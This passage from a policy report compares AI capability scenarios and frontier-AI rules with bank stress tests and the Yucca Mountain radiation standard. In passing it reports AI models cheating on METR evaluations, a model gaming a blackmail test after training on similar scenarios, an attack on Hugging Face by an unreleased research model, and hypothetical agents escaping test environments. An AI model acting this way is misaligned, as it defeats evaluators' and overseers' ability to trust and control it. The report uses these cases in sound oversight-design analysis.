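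Hobbs and colleagues give each trajectory a historical parallel. Passenger aircraft stopped getting faster around 1960, antibiotic discovery slowed once the easiest ones had been found, computer chips kept doubling in power for five decades, and DNA sequencing became cheaper at an accelerating rate. All four patterns occur in technology, but these parallels don't show which one AI will follow.

### Why the scenarios have no probabilities

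Neither government body says how likely its scenarios are. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the uncertainty is too great. The nine experts they interviewed had little confidence in their predictions and disagreed with each other. The Government Office for Science treats likelihoods as out of scope and argues that calculating probabilities cannot resolve uncertainty this deep. A figure such as "23% for acceleration" would suggest a precision that nobody has, and officials might then prepare only for the scenario rated most likely.

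Assigning probabilities to the scenarios is also technically difficult, because probabilities add up to 100% only if the scenarios do not overlap and leave nothing out. The OECD's expert group had planned "mutually exclusive" scenarios, according to an OECD (2025) meeting summary, but the four it published omit some plausible futures, such as one in which AI advances quickly until 2027 and then stops advancing. The British scenarios overlap, since the office expects the real future to combine parts of several.

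Both documents still contain judgements of likelihood. Most of the OECD's experts expected something like "slows" or "continues" in 2030, though they considered a much wider range plausible. The British office states as a key finding that AI capabilities will continue to increase, and none of its 2026 scenarios includes a plateau. Leaving out a plateau, which the OECD had called plausible four months earlier, amounts to treating it as very unlikely without giving a number that anyone could challenge.

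The three publications are also not independent. Hobbs and colleagues interviewed Bengio and a member of Britain's AI Security Institute, and had input from the Safety Report's writing team. The British office thanks Hobbs, among other outside experts, for advice or review, and the institute helped write the British scenarios. This overlap is normal in a small field, but it makes agreement between the three weaker evidence than agreement between separate assessments would be.

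### One decision in four futures

An invented example shows how the missing probabilities and the choice of end date can affect a spending decision. A health ministry can replace its hospitals' vulnerable computer networks for £350 million. The work would take from 2027 to 2029, and from 2030 the new networks would prevent damage from cyberattacks. The amount of damage prevented each year would depend on how good the attackers' AI has become. For simplicity, that amount stays the same after 2030.

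| Trajectory | Damage prevented each year | Total by the end of 2030 | Total by the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | £50 million | £50 million | £300 million |
| Progress slows | £100 million | £100 million | £600 million |
| Progress continues | £300 million | £300 million | £1.8 billion |
| Progress accelerates | £1 billion | £1 billion | £6 billion |

If the ministry counts benefits only until the end of 2030, the new networks are worth their price only if progress accelerates. If it counts them until 2035, the networks are worth their price in every scenario except a stall. An official who stops counting at 2030 because the scenarios end there would wrongly reject the investment in two of the four scenarios.

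If the end date stays at 2030 and the official, having no probabilities, gives each future 25%, the average benefit is about £363 million and the ministry should go ahead. If "slows" and "continues" are instead 40% likely each and the two extremes 10% each, the average falls to £265 million and it should not. Equal weights favour going ahead, despite looking neutral, because they give acceleration 25% instead of 10%, and acceleration accounts for £250 million of the £363 million.

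The ministry could avoid using probabilities by choosing the option with the smallest worst-case regret. Replacing the networks would waste £300 million if progress stalls, and keeping the old ones would forfeit £650 million in savings if progress accelerates, so by this rule the ministry should replace them. But without the acceleration scenario, keeping the old networks would be the better choice in every remaining future. Whoever chooses the scenarios can therefore determine the decision without stating a probability.

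The British office advises officials to test policies against all five scenarios, but in its own case study the Department of Health and Social Care used only the three in which AI is highly capable. The department assumed that advanced AI would exist and asked how the health system should use and govern it. This is a sensible way to find out what pressures such AI would put on hospitals, but it cannot show what happens if the health service relies on AI that arrives late, for instance by training too few radiologists.

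The case for publishing some probabilities is therefore stronger than the British office allows, but the probabilities should be for measurable outcomes rather than whole stories. The OECD could ask its experts how likely it is that the task length in mid-2030 will be under a day, between a day and a month, or longer. These ranges cover every possibility without overlapping. Publishing each expert's answer would show how far they disagree, and in 2030 anyone could check who had been right. The stories would still be useful for matters that can't be reduced to a single number, such as how countries might react to each other.

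### From six months to 2030

Developers' assessments cover far shorter periods than the OECD's scenarios, which run from October 2025 to mid-2030, about 56 months. METR's conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was meant to hold for six months, and Anthropic has to publish a new risk report at least every six months.

Neither developers' reports nor the government scenarios cover most of what a government has to decide. A developer's report describes particular models, safeguards and pathways to harm, but it does not cover the models of 2028. The scenarios describe the world of 2030 but not any particular company's safeguards, and they give few dates for what happens before then. In both of Britain's slow scenarios, progress slows only after 2028, so an official looking for signs of a slowdown in 2027 would find none even if one of these scenarios were coming true.

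Intermediate checkpoints would fill part of this gap. The British office tells officials to ask how they would know which future is approaching and what they would need to measure, but it doesn't answer these questions itself. The OECD's trajectories are easier to check because their assumptions about task length give a figure for any date.

### The trajectories at the end of 2026

Hobbs and colleagues start from METR's estimate of a 137-minute time horizon for GPT-5. If progress stalls, the horizon doubles once and then stops growing. If progress continues, it doubles every seven months. If progress slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, and if it accelerates, each takes about 10% less time. The table applies these rules from late 2025, with a first doubling of seven months in every scenario except the stall. METR's estimate for GPT-5 is 214 minutes on its newer task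 suite, so the last column repeats the calculation from that figure.

| Trajectory | End of 2026, from 137 minutes | End of 2026, from 214 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | 5 hours | 7 hours |
| Progress slows | 8 hours | 12 hours |
| Progress continues | 9 hours | 14 hours |
| Progress accelerates | 10 hours | 15 hours |

Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached a task horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, when the OECD published its paper, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours that spring. On this measure, AI was more than half a year ahead of even the fastest trajectory. But METR's margin of error at this length is much wider than the differences between the three growing trajectories, so nobody could have used task horizons to tell them apart by the end of 2026, even if the models had stayed within the expected range.

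A stall at the 2025 level is nevertheless no longer plausible, though a later plateau is, and Hobbs and colleagues allow for one. Whether software skills have already reached the "slows" level for 2030 depends on whether "2 days" means 48 hours or two working days. Mythos Preview was well short of 48 hours but had roughly reached two working days. The paper's figure of 24 days for "continues" assumes 24-hour days, since eight doublings of 137 minutes make about 585 hours. At eight working hours a day, that would be 73 days. The paper's annex also gives GPT-5's task length once as 217 minutes, probably a misreading of 2 hours 17 minutes. An outside reviewer could have caught both problems with simple arithmetic.

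Under the acceleration rule, if the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 70 months. The formula thus implies tasks of infinite length in 2031. It gives usable numbers only because the scenarios end shortly before then, and extending this trajectory to a later end date would require a different formula.

Other evidence from late 2026 also points to faster progress than the OECD saw in its evidence, which ends in October 2025. The faster growth that METR found on Anthropic's capability index began that month, and two models have since solved AISI's hardest simulated network. Both results concern work that computers can check, where Hobbs and colleagues expected the fastest gains. AI models still did poorly on more open-ended work, such as OpenAI's longer in-house research tasks and designing evaluations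 for METR. The "accelerates" trajectory requires human-level creativity, social skills and learning on the job by 2030, and a year of rapid progress in software and hacking is weak evidence that AI will achieve any of these.

The meaning of "progress continues" has since changed. The British office reports that task lengths rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling every three months, but an annex to the same document gives a doubling time of seven months. If task lengths double every seven months from there, they will reach about 2,000 hours by mid-2030, or roughly one working year. If they double every 131 days, the rate METR calculated from data since 2023, they will reach more than 50,000 hours, or about 26 working years. Both would count as a continuation of the current trend, so a scenario with that name needs to specify the rate and the period it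 is based on.

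## Bank stress tests and nuclear waste rules

American authorities have written scenarios and time horizons into binding rules for banking and nuclear waste, whereas the British and OECD scenarios don't require any company to change anything. A bank that does badly in the Federal Reserve's hypothetical recession normally has to hold more capital. The Department of Energy had to show that its planned waste repository under Yucca Mountain in Nevada would meet radiation limits over a period that another agency chose. Opponents challenged both sets of rules in court.

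### The Federal Reserve's imaginary recession

The Federal Reserve helped run the first of these tests in 2009, when investors could not tell which large banks were still sound. Supervisors tested 19 institutions against a recession deeper and longer than forecasters expected (Barr, 2025, *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*). Ten had to raise $75 billion in total within six months, and nine found private investors. Barr, a Fed governor who worked at the Treasury at the time, thinks the promise of public money for banks that fell short played a big part in this success.

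The test later became annual. Its main scenario, called "severely adverse", is the same recession for every bank. For 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) and its later comparison with the previous year give these main variables:

| Variable | Change in the 2026 scenario |
|---|---|
| Unemployment | Rises by about 5.5 percentage points, to 10% |
| Economic output | Falls by 4.6% from peak to trough |
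| House prices | Fall by about 30% |
| Commercial property prices | Fall by 39% |

Banks with large trading operations also face a sudden shock to financial markets, and some must assume that their largest trading partner defaults. The Fed stresses that these scenarios are not forecasts. Its rule sets peak unemployment at 10% or more, so the assumed rise in unemployment is larger when the economy is doing well. Borrowers look safest at the end of a boom, so a test that only made current conditions somewhat worse would be too mild when banks were taking the most risk.

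A scenario's severity is hard to express in one number. Output fell by 7.8% in the Fed's 2025 scenario and by 4.6% in its 2026 scenario (Federal Reserve, 2026), yet the Fed called the two similar in severity. A bank that lends mostly against office buildings has more reason to care about the 39% fall in property prices than about the fall in output.

The Fed's own models then estimate each bank's losses and income from detailed data that the banks supply. The test runs for nine quarters, according to the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026). Barr says the scenario covers three years because the banks' capital plans do. The choice of horizon in this mature system therefore depends partly on administrative convenience.

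Capital is the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses, and regulators measure it as a share of the bank's assets, weighted by risk. Since 2020, the Fed has used the test to set an extra requirement called the stress capital buffer:

buffer = fall in the capital ratio during the test + one year of planned dividends

The buffer is at least 2.5%. If a bank's ratio falls from 12% to 9% in the test and its planned dividends equal 0.5% of its weighted assets, its buffer is 3.5%, on top of the basic minimum. If the ratio falls by only one point, the formula gives 1.5% and the bank gets the 2.5% floor. A slightly harsher scenario would not change the second bank's buffer. But banks have a strong interest in the test's details because a harsher scenario can raise the capital they must hold. If the first bank had $500 billion in weighted assets, each further point of decline in its ratio would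 raise its requirement by $5 billion.

### The case for keeping the test secret

Until the recent reforms, the Fed published each year's scenario and a description of its models, but not all the details of how the models estimated banks' losses in a recession. Barr opposes full disclosure, which he compares to "handing out the questions to the test in advance", because the test is meant to show how banks would cope with conditions they did not fully expect.

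His best evidence is a trick some banks used in the late 2010s. They bought short-term financial contracts that would pay out in a deep recession resembling the test. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession extremely unlikely, and for some banks they reduced projected losses by billions of dollars. They offered little real protection, because a bank would have had to keep renewing them at prohibitive prices once a real recession began. But much of the model was still secret at the time, so secrecy did not prevent the trick, and supervisors had to deal with it afterwards.

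Barr also expects public comments to weaken the test, because banks will object only to the parts of a model that overstate their losses. Suppose a model has ten errors that cancel out, five raising a bank's buffer by 0.1 percentage points each and five lowering it by the same amount. If the bank's comments lead the Fed to fix only the first five, the buffer will be 0.5 percentage points too low, even though each correction was right.

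In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), Barr adds that banks may rely on the Fed's models instead of developing their own, which he calls a "model monoculture". If many banks then bought the assets that the Fed's models treated most leniently, one mistake in a model could weaken the whole banking system. A long comment process would also make the models slow to change. Barr cites Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two giant mortgage companies whose official stress tests became formulaic and missed the growing risks before the 2008 crisis.

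### The case for disclosure

Michelle Bowman (2025), the Fed's vice chair for supervision, argues the opposite in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*. She objects that the programme has had limited transparency, results that vary unreasonably from year to year and no meaningful way to appeal. These problems make it hard for banks to plan their capital and leave the public unable to judge whether the requirements match the risks.

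Bowman's argument is strong on fairness. If a bank's buffer rises from 3% to 4%, the bank needs to know whether it has taken more risk, the test's hypothetical recession has become harsher or the Fed has changed its model. It can hardly contest an error in an equation it has never seen. Bowman also expects public feedback to make the models more reliable, but she gives no example of a mistake outsiders have found, whereas Barr has a documented case of gaming.

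Barr proposes to avoid the conflict by separating the test from the capital requirement. The Fed would set higher capital buffers by ordinary regulation and use the stress tests to learn about risks. It would run more scenarios and have more freedom to change them. Banks would gain less from gaming a test, and the legal argument for letting them comment on it would disappear. However, capital requirements would reflect each bank's risks less closely, so Barr would let the Fed impose special requirements on a bank in exceptional cases.

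### The lawsuit and the reforms of 2025 and 2026

Bank trade associations sued the Fed in December 2024 over the stress test's role in setting capital. The American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute were among them (ABA Banking Journal, *Fed advances proposal to add transparency to large bank stress tests*, 2025). They argued that the Fed should publish its proposed models and scenarios for comment. The Fed promised that month to do so. Bowman was disappointed that it acted only once a lawsuit was inevitable.

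In October 2025 the Fed voted 6 to 1 for two proposals, with Barr dissenting. One covered the models and the disclosure process, and the other covered the scenarios for 2026, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025). A staff memo from the Federal Reserve (2025) lists what the Fed would publish: each model's equations, variables and coefficients, its assumptions and limitations, the reasons for modelling decisions, and the alternatives. With this information, which is far more than any AI developer's risk report discloses, an outsider could work out how much any one assumption contributes to the result.

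The Fed released these details with the proposal, before anyone could comment on whether it should. Barr objected that the disclosure could not be reversed. He also calculated that three of the revised models would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion, in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Fed expected a change to its income model to offset most of this, but Barr doubted that the offset would last because the new income model relied on estimates from the banks.

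The 2026 test went ahead without the usual update to banks' capital buffers. In February the Fed decided to keep the existing buffers until 2027, when it could use models that took account of public comments. Barr (2026) dissented again in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, because the frozen buffers would not reflect the banks' current risks. In June the Federal Reserve (2026) announced that all 32 banks had stayed above their minimum capital requirements despite more than $708 billion in hypothetical loan losses. Their combined capital ratio fell by only 1.6 percentage points.

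*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Fed adopted the final rules on 30 September, again by 6 to 1. The Fed will now invite comments every year on the scenarios and on any important changes to the models. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, a Brazilian news report, describes two other changes. Banks with large trading operations will face two market shocks a year, and only the one that causes the larger loss will count. From 2028, the Fed will also average each bank's results over two years. The Fed expects the reforms to make capital requirements about 50% less volatile without materially changing their overall level.

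Averaging alone could explain that figure, even if the models did not improve. If a bank's results vary randomly around the same level, averaging the two most recent results halves the typical change from one year to the next. The drawback is that averaged results take longer to reflect a real rise in risk. If a bank's results were 3%, 3%, 5% and 5% in four successive years, its averaged result would be 4% in the third year and would reach 5% only in the fourth.

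The new calendar may reduce gaming in another way. According to ABA Banking Journal, the Fed proposed to start each test from banks' balance sheets on 30 September instead of 31 December. If it kept publishing its proposed scenarios in October, banks would see them too late to change the balance sheets being tested. But banks would still know the models, which change less than the scenarios, and could buy assets whose risks those models underestimate.

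### Stress tests for AI in finance

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee of Britain's Parliament urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, to run AI-specific stress tests. Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) reports that the committee wanted firms to prepare for market shocks set off by automated systems. Such tests would examine the banks and markets that use AI, whereas AISI and METR test the AI models themselves.

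The committee worried especially about herd behaviour, in which AI trading systems could turn a shock into a crisis by making similar decisions, according to FStech's *Treasury Committee demands AI stress tests as finance sector risks crisis*. Suppose ten firms each have a 10% chance of selling heavily on a bad day. The chance that at least eight of them sell together is about 1 in 2.7 million if they decide independently, but 10% if they all follow the same model. Testing one firm at a time would miss this difference. Similarly, the Fed's test does not estimate how trouble at one large bank would spread to others. Barr argues that the Fed should make up for this with cautious assumptions elsewhere in its models.

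The Bank of England rejected the committee's charge that it was taking a "wait and see" approach. Its deputy governor for financial stability sent the reply, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), on 1 April. *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the Bank was already using scenario analysis and simulations, and that its tests would focus on herding. The Bank was also working with other countries to understand how AI agents might affect trading.

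This answers part of the committee's request. Simulations can show how a sell-off might spread, which is the right thing to study when the concern is herding, but they do not by themselves give each firm a result or require it to fix a weakness. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee thought firms had not yet deployed advanced AI in ways that endangered the financial system, though it warned the risk could rise rapidly.

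The Treasury Committee was harsher about the finance ministry. Parliament had already given the government powers to bring important technology suppliers under financial supervision, and the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, complained that these powers were "sitting unused". The ministry expected to make its first decisions during 2026 but would not commit to including the major AI and cloud companies by the end of that year. Without such powers, a regulator can make a bank prepare for the failure of an AI model that many firms use, but has much less influence over the company that runs the model.

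### Ten thousand years at Yucca Mountain

Congress chose Yucca Mountain as the burial site for America's most radioactive waste. A 1992 law required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write health standards for the site that were "based upon and consistent with" advice from the National Academy of Sciences. The Department of Energy would then have to show the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses such sites, that its design met the standards.

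In its 1995 report, the Academy advised the EPA to limit people's exposure at the time of peak risk, whenever that came. The peak could come very late, because the waste containers corrode slowly and groundwater takes time to carry radioactive material to where people live. The Academy thought scientists could assess most of the physical processes for about a million years, because the site's geology would stay stable for that long. It found no scientific basis for stopping at 10,000 years (Federal Register, 2009).

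The EPA still limited its 2001 standard to 10,000 years. During that period, a hypothetical person with high but reasonable exposure could receive no more than 15 millirem of radiation a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA’s Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain*. Nevada and others sued.

In July 2004 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the 10,000-year period in *Nuclear Energy Institute v. EPA* because it was inconsistent with the Academy's recommendations. The court rejected the remaining challenges to the EPA's rule. In High Country News' *Court says Yucca Mountain design unsafe*, the nuclear industry's representative, Steve Kraft, stressed that the judges had never called 10,000 years "wrong or unsafe". The EPA also points out that the court did not find that its standards gave too little protection.

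Both are right, which makes the case a useful precedent. Congress had told the EPA to follow an independent body's advice, so the judges could compare the agency's choice with a published document instead of working out for themselves how long a repository must stay safe. Without that instruction, Nevada would have had to argue that 10,000 years was unreasonable in itself, which would probably have been much harder.

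The EPA (2008) replaced the standard with one in two parts. The limit stays at 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years and then rises to 100 millirem a year until one million years after disposal. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission changed its own rule to match. Three invented repositories show the effect:

| Highest yearly dose in the first 10,000 years | Highest yearly dose after that | 2001 standard | 2008 standard |
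|---|---|---|---|
| 5 millirem | 60 millirem | Passes | Passes |
| 5 millirem | 250 millirem | Passes | Fails |
| 20 millirem | 20 millirem | Fails | Fails |

An assessment over the old period would have missed a repository like the second. But the first still passes with a peak dose three times that of the third, because its peak comes later. The rule allows a person born 11,000 years after disposal to receive nearly seven times as much radiation as one born 100 years after it. Uncertainty about the distant future is a poor reason for this difference, since the later person is no less vulnerable to radiation. A defender of the rule could reply that estimates for hundreds of thousands of years ahead are so uncertain that a very strict limit would mostly test the modellers' assumptions.

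### The drillers who notice nothing

The Academy was much less confident about predicting human behaviour than about predicting geology. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Academy found no scientific basis for predicting what people will do thousands of years ahead. For example, nobody can estimate how likely it is that someone will drill into the repository long after its warning signs have disappeared.

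The EPA therefore prescribed the event. The Department of Energy must assume that people exploring for groundwater, using today's ordinary methods, drill a single hole through a decayed waste container and into the water-bearing rock below. It must also assume that they do not notice the container and that nobody seals the hole carefully afterwards. The department has to work out the earliest time when the containers would be weak enough for someone to drill through one without noticing, and calculate the radiation that would reach people through the groundwater.

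Like the Fed's recession, the drilling accident is a stress test, not a forecast. The rule fixes the drilling method and the number of holes, so the department cannot choose an easier test. But a repository could pass and still be vulnerable to two holes, or to an intruder who wants the waste.

### What AI regulators could borrow

The simplest feature of bank stress tests to copy is the common scenario. Every bank faces the same hypothetical recession, while AI developers mostly choose their own pathways and test conditions, which makes their conclusions hard to compare. A regulator could require every developer to assess a few shared scenarios in addition to its own. It would still need the developers' own scenarios, since a company knows more than the regulator about how it uses its models. It would also need access to detailed data similar to the Fed's, whereas AISI and METR have had to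 rely largely on developers' cooperation.

The argument for secrecy is stronger for AI than for banking, because a developer can train a model directly on a known test. When Anthropic trained a model on scenarios similar to the blackmail test, it got a near-perfect score without improving as much elsewhere. But the scenario only has to stay secret until the tested version is final. The regulator could publish its scoring rules and the general type of scenario in advance, have the developer hand over an exact copy of the model, and only then reveal the particular scenario. After the test, it could publish everything so that outsiders could look for mistakes.

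An AI model is easier to freeze in this way than a bank, whose balance sheet changes every day. But the regulator would have to write new scenarios for every round, because later models could train on the published ones. This would be a lot of work, since AISI took five months to build its Zero Energy range. The Fed's rule of counting the worse of two market shocks would also help, because a developer that guessed one scenario correctly would gain little if the other one counted.

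AI regulators should not copy the practice of averaging bank stress test results over two years. Banks need stable requirements to plan their capital, but an AI regulator needs to know about a sudden jump in risk immediately. If a developer's models had a 1% estimated risk of some disaster last year and have an 8% risk now, the average of 4.5% would understate the current risk.

Regulators could also prescribe an accident for AI developers to analyze, as the nuclear waste rules do with drilling. Nobody knows how likely a group of AI agents is to escape from a test environment, so a regulator could assume that it has happened and require the developer to show how soon its staff would notice, what the agents could reach in the meantime and how quickly the company could shut them down. OpenAI's staff missed or misjudged several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face, and such an exercise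 might have revealed that weakness without anyone predicting the attack.

Yucca Mountain is also a good model for choosing a harm horizon. The Academy wanted the assessment to extend to the time of greatest risk. For AI, that time depends on how a developer releases a model. Nobody can recall the copies of a model with public weights, so its danger may peak years after release, when people have built better tools around it. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, although people may keep what they have learned or made with it. A law could ask an independent scientific body to recommend the horizon for each case and require the regulator to follow that advice unless the legislature changes the law. Courts could then enforce the horizon without needing expertise in AI.

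### Where the comparison breaks down

Banks have lent money through many recessions, and the Fed calibrates its scenarios to that history, so it can estimate how many borrowers default when unemployment reaches 10%. AI assessors have only a small number of serious incidents to work from, many of them from 2026, and no AI-caused catastrophe. A regulator could still prescribe an AI scenario, but estimating the resulting harm would require much more judgement. Even plentiful data does not guarantee a good test, as the stress tests of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac showed.

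The systems under test also change at very different speeds. Nine quarters is a short time for a bank's loan book, because much of it is loans that last for years. If AI task horizons keep doubling every four months, they will grow more than a hundredfold in that time. In this respect, a million-year assessment of rock can be easier than a two-year assessment of AI, because the rock will behave much the same throughout. The EPA could also confine unpredictable human behaviour at Yucca Mountain to one prescribed accident, whereas most of the risk from AI comes from how people and models respond to each other.

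Finally, each of the older fields has a common unit for harm. A billion dollars lost on credit cards uses up as much capital as a billion lost on office buildings, and a millirem measures radiation dose whatever route the radiation took. AI harms include deaths, stolen data, sabotaged research and the loss of human control, and people disagree about how to weigh them against each other. The remedies have no common unit either. A bank with a capital shortfall of $2 billion has to find $2 billion, while a developer that fails a test can add monitoring, restrict access or stop using the model, and regulators have no formula for how much monitoring makes up for a given increase in risk.

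## What European and American rules require developers to state

The European Union and three American states require frontier AI developers to assess severe risks and to explain part of that work to officials or the public. Developers still choose most of the scenarios and test conditions themselves. No frontier AI law gives regulators as much control as the Federal Reserve has over its bank stress test, where it decides which recession banks must survive. The rules differ mainly in how much a developer has to explain and who can read the full explanation.

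### Scenarios and tests in the European Code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that explains how to meet these duties. Independent experts drafted its rules on severe risks, which appear in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The drafters assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow these rules, and warned that the calculation threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

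Every company that signs must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful people. It must also look for other risks, including those to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. The cyberattack requirement goes further than Anthropic's voluntary policy, which does not count cyberattacks among its core threat models.

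The developer writes the scenarios for each risk, and the Code requires only that their number and detail be "appropriate". The developer must then model how the harm could occur, using methods that are at least "state of the art". The Code's glossary defines this term as the forefront of research, governance and technology beyond best practice, but it doesn't name any methods, so the complaint by Jackson and colleagues about the term is mostly still valid.

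The developer also estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate", and it need not specify a time period, so a developer could call an attack "unlikely" without saying whether that means this year or this decade.

The rules for tests are more specific. A test must have internal validity, which means its results are accurate for the conditions tested. A developer can show this with large samples and repeated runs under different conditions. The test must also have external validity, which means its results are a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. A developer can show this, for example, by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. Other researchers must be able to reproduce the results.

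The Code requires elicitation to match both what the attackers in the scenario could do and the tools that ordinary users will have. A developer that tested a model only under its customers' conditions would meet only the second requirement. The Code also considers a minimum of 20 business days appropriate for most tests.

Independent evaluators must test the model too, unless the developer searched properly and found nobody qualified, or the model is "similarly safe" to an earlier one. To use the second exception, the developer has to show that it foresees no materially different risk scenario and that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences. Those differences could add up if each model served as the reference for the next. The Code limits this by accepting only reference models that went through the full assessment or were on the market before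 the Code was published.

### Safety margins and forecasts

A signatory divides each of the four main risks into measurable tiers based on what its models can do. At least one tier must be above the level the assessed model has reached. Before deciding that a risk is acceptable, the signatory has to add a safety margin. The margin should allow for weak elicitation, improvements after the test, safeguard failures, and the accuracy of similar assessments in the past.

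The Code doesn't say how large the margin should be. In a hypothetical case, a developer considers a model acceptable if it scores below 60 points on a test of hacking skill. If weak elicitation could hide 5 points and better tools could add 8 before the next assessment, any measured score above 47 should count as a failure. An outsider could then dispute the 5-point and 8-point estimates, which is easier than disputing whether the model is "safe".

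The developer must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but it has to justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties. None of the three state laws requires such a forecast. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, could later compare the forecast with what happened. If a developer expected to exceed a tier in 2028 but did so in early 2027, the office would have good reason to demand a wider margin next time.

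These forecasts concern capability, so they do not give a harm horizon. A developer could correctly predict that its models will be able to help with a weapon by 2028 without stating how many years of possible attacks its risk assessment covers.

### The Model Report

Before putting a model on the market, a signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report. The report has to explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, how large the safety margins are and how the signatory decided to go ahead. It must describe the signatory's assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other products. It also compares the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk when the model's capabilities are fully elicited, and outlines how the signatory plans to improve the model over the next six months.

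For an outside reviewer, the most useful requirement is probably that the developer list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. This limits how long the conclusion is valid without setting a fixed end date. For example, if a developer's argument relies on people supervising the model's work, the developer should state in its report that the argument fails once customers let the model run alone for days.

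The developer must also describe how it ran and scored each relevant test and how it elicited the model's capabilities, and attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Five samples are too few to reliably reveal a rare problem. METR's reviewers confirmed cheating in 14 of 385 runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Five runs picked at random would have had only a 17% chance of including one of them, while a hundred would almost certainly have included at least one. The AI Office can ask for more samples. The developer must also add any run that materially affects the understanding of a risk, but it can do so only if someone has noticed the run.

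A signatory must update the report when it has reason to believe the justification no longer holds. Reasons to update include a listed condition coming true, the model gaining new tools or more computing power, a serious incident or near miss involving the same or a similar model, and new evidence that the original tests were misleading. If the signatory deliberately changes the model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

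The developer also updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It can skip an update if nothing relevant about the model has changed, if the model is "similarly safe", or if it will release a more capable model in less than a month.

The report is due before a model goes on the market, so a research model that the developer never releases does not seem to need one. The model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was an unreleased research model. The Code still calls for lighter tests throughout development, and a report on a released model must describe how the company uses that model to develop or oversee other models.

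The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those that national security laws require. The public gets at most a summary, and only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Some independent evaluators get free access to released models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. A developer normally can't hold back these evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. METR had weaker protection in October 2026, when Anthropic could have vetoed its review.

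### What the Commission can do

The Code is voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, following it is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the AI Act. A company that refuses to sign must still meet the Act's duties and show in some other way that it does. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the safety chapter in 2025 as a minimum standard of practice that could shape expectations outside Europe.

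The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes that year as a grace period for companies to work with the AI Office. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand documents under the AI Act. If these are not enough, it can test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can require a company to reduce a serious risk, to restrict a model or to withdraw it from the market, and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Businesses that build products on a model may file a complaint, but the Act gives the general public no comparable right to challenge a developer's scenarios.

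These powers are only useful if officials can recognise a missing scenario. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. They also warned that nobody there had the job of following frontier developments and working out what they meant for enforcement.

### California's published frameworks

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. AGORA's database of AI laws includes the full text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Most of the law's duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

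Such a company must publish a framework that describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and manages the risk from its internal use of models. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish the new version, with its reasons, within 30 days of a material change. The law doesn't prescribe thresholds or tests, but it makes promises that used to be voluntary enforceable, because a company that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty.

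The company must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The report gives practical details, such as the model's languages and intended uses, and summarizes the risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report. The company does not have to disclose the number of attempts, the computing budget or the elicitation method, so a reader may learn that a model stayed below a threshold without learning how hard testers tried to push it over.

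SB 53 deals with internal use more directly than the European Model Report does. It requires companies to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. OpenAI's unreleased research model could have appeared in one, although a summary can only include risks that the company looked for in its own assessment.

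Under SB 53, a company may redact its public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the type of redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law gives outsiders no routine right to see that version.

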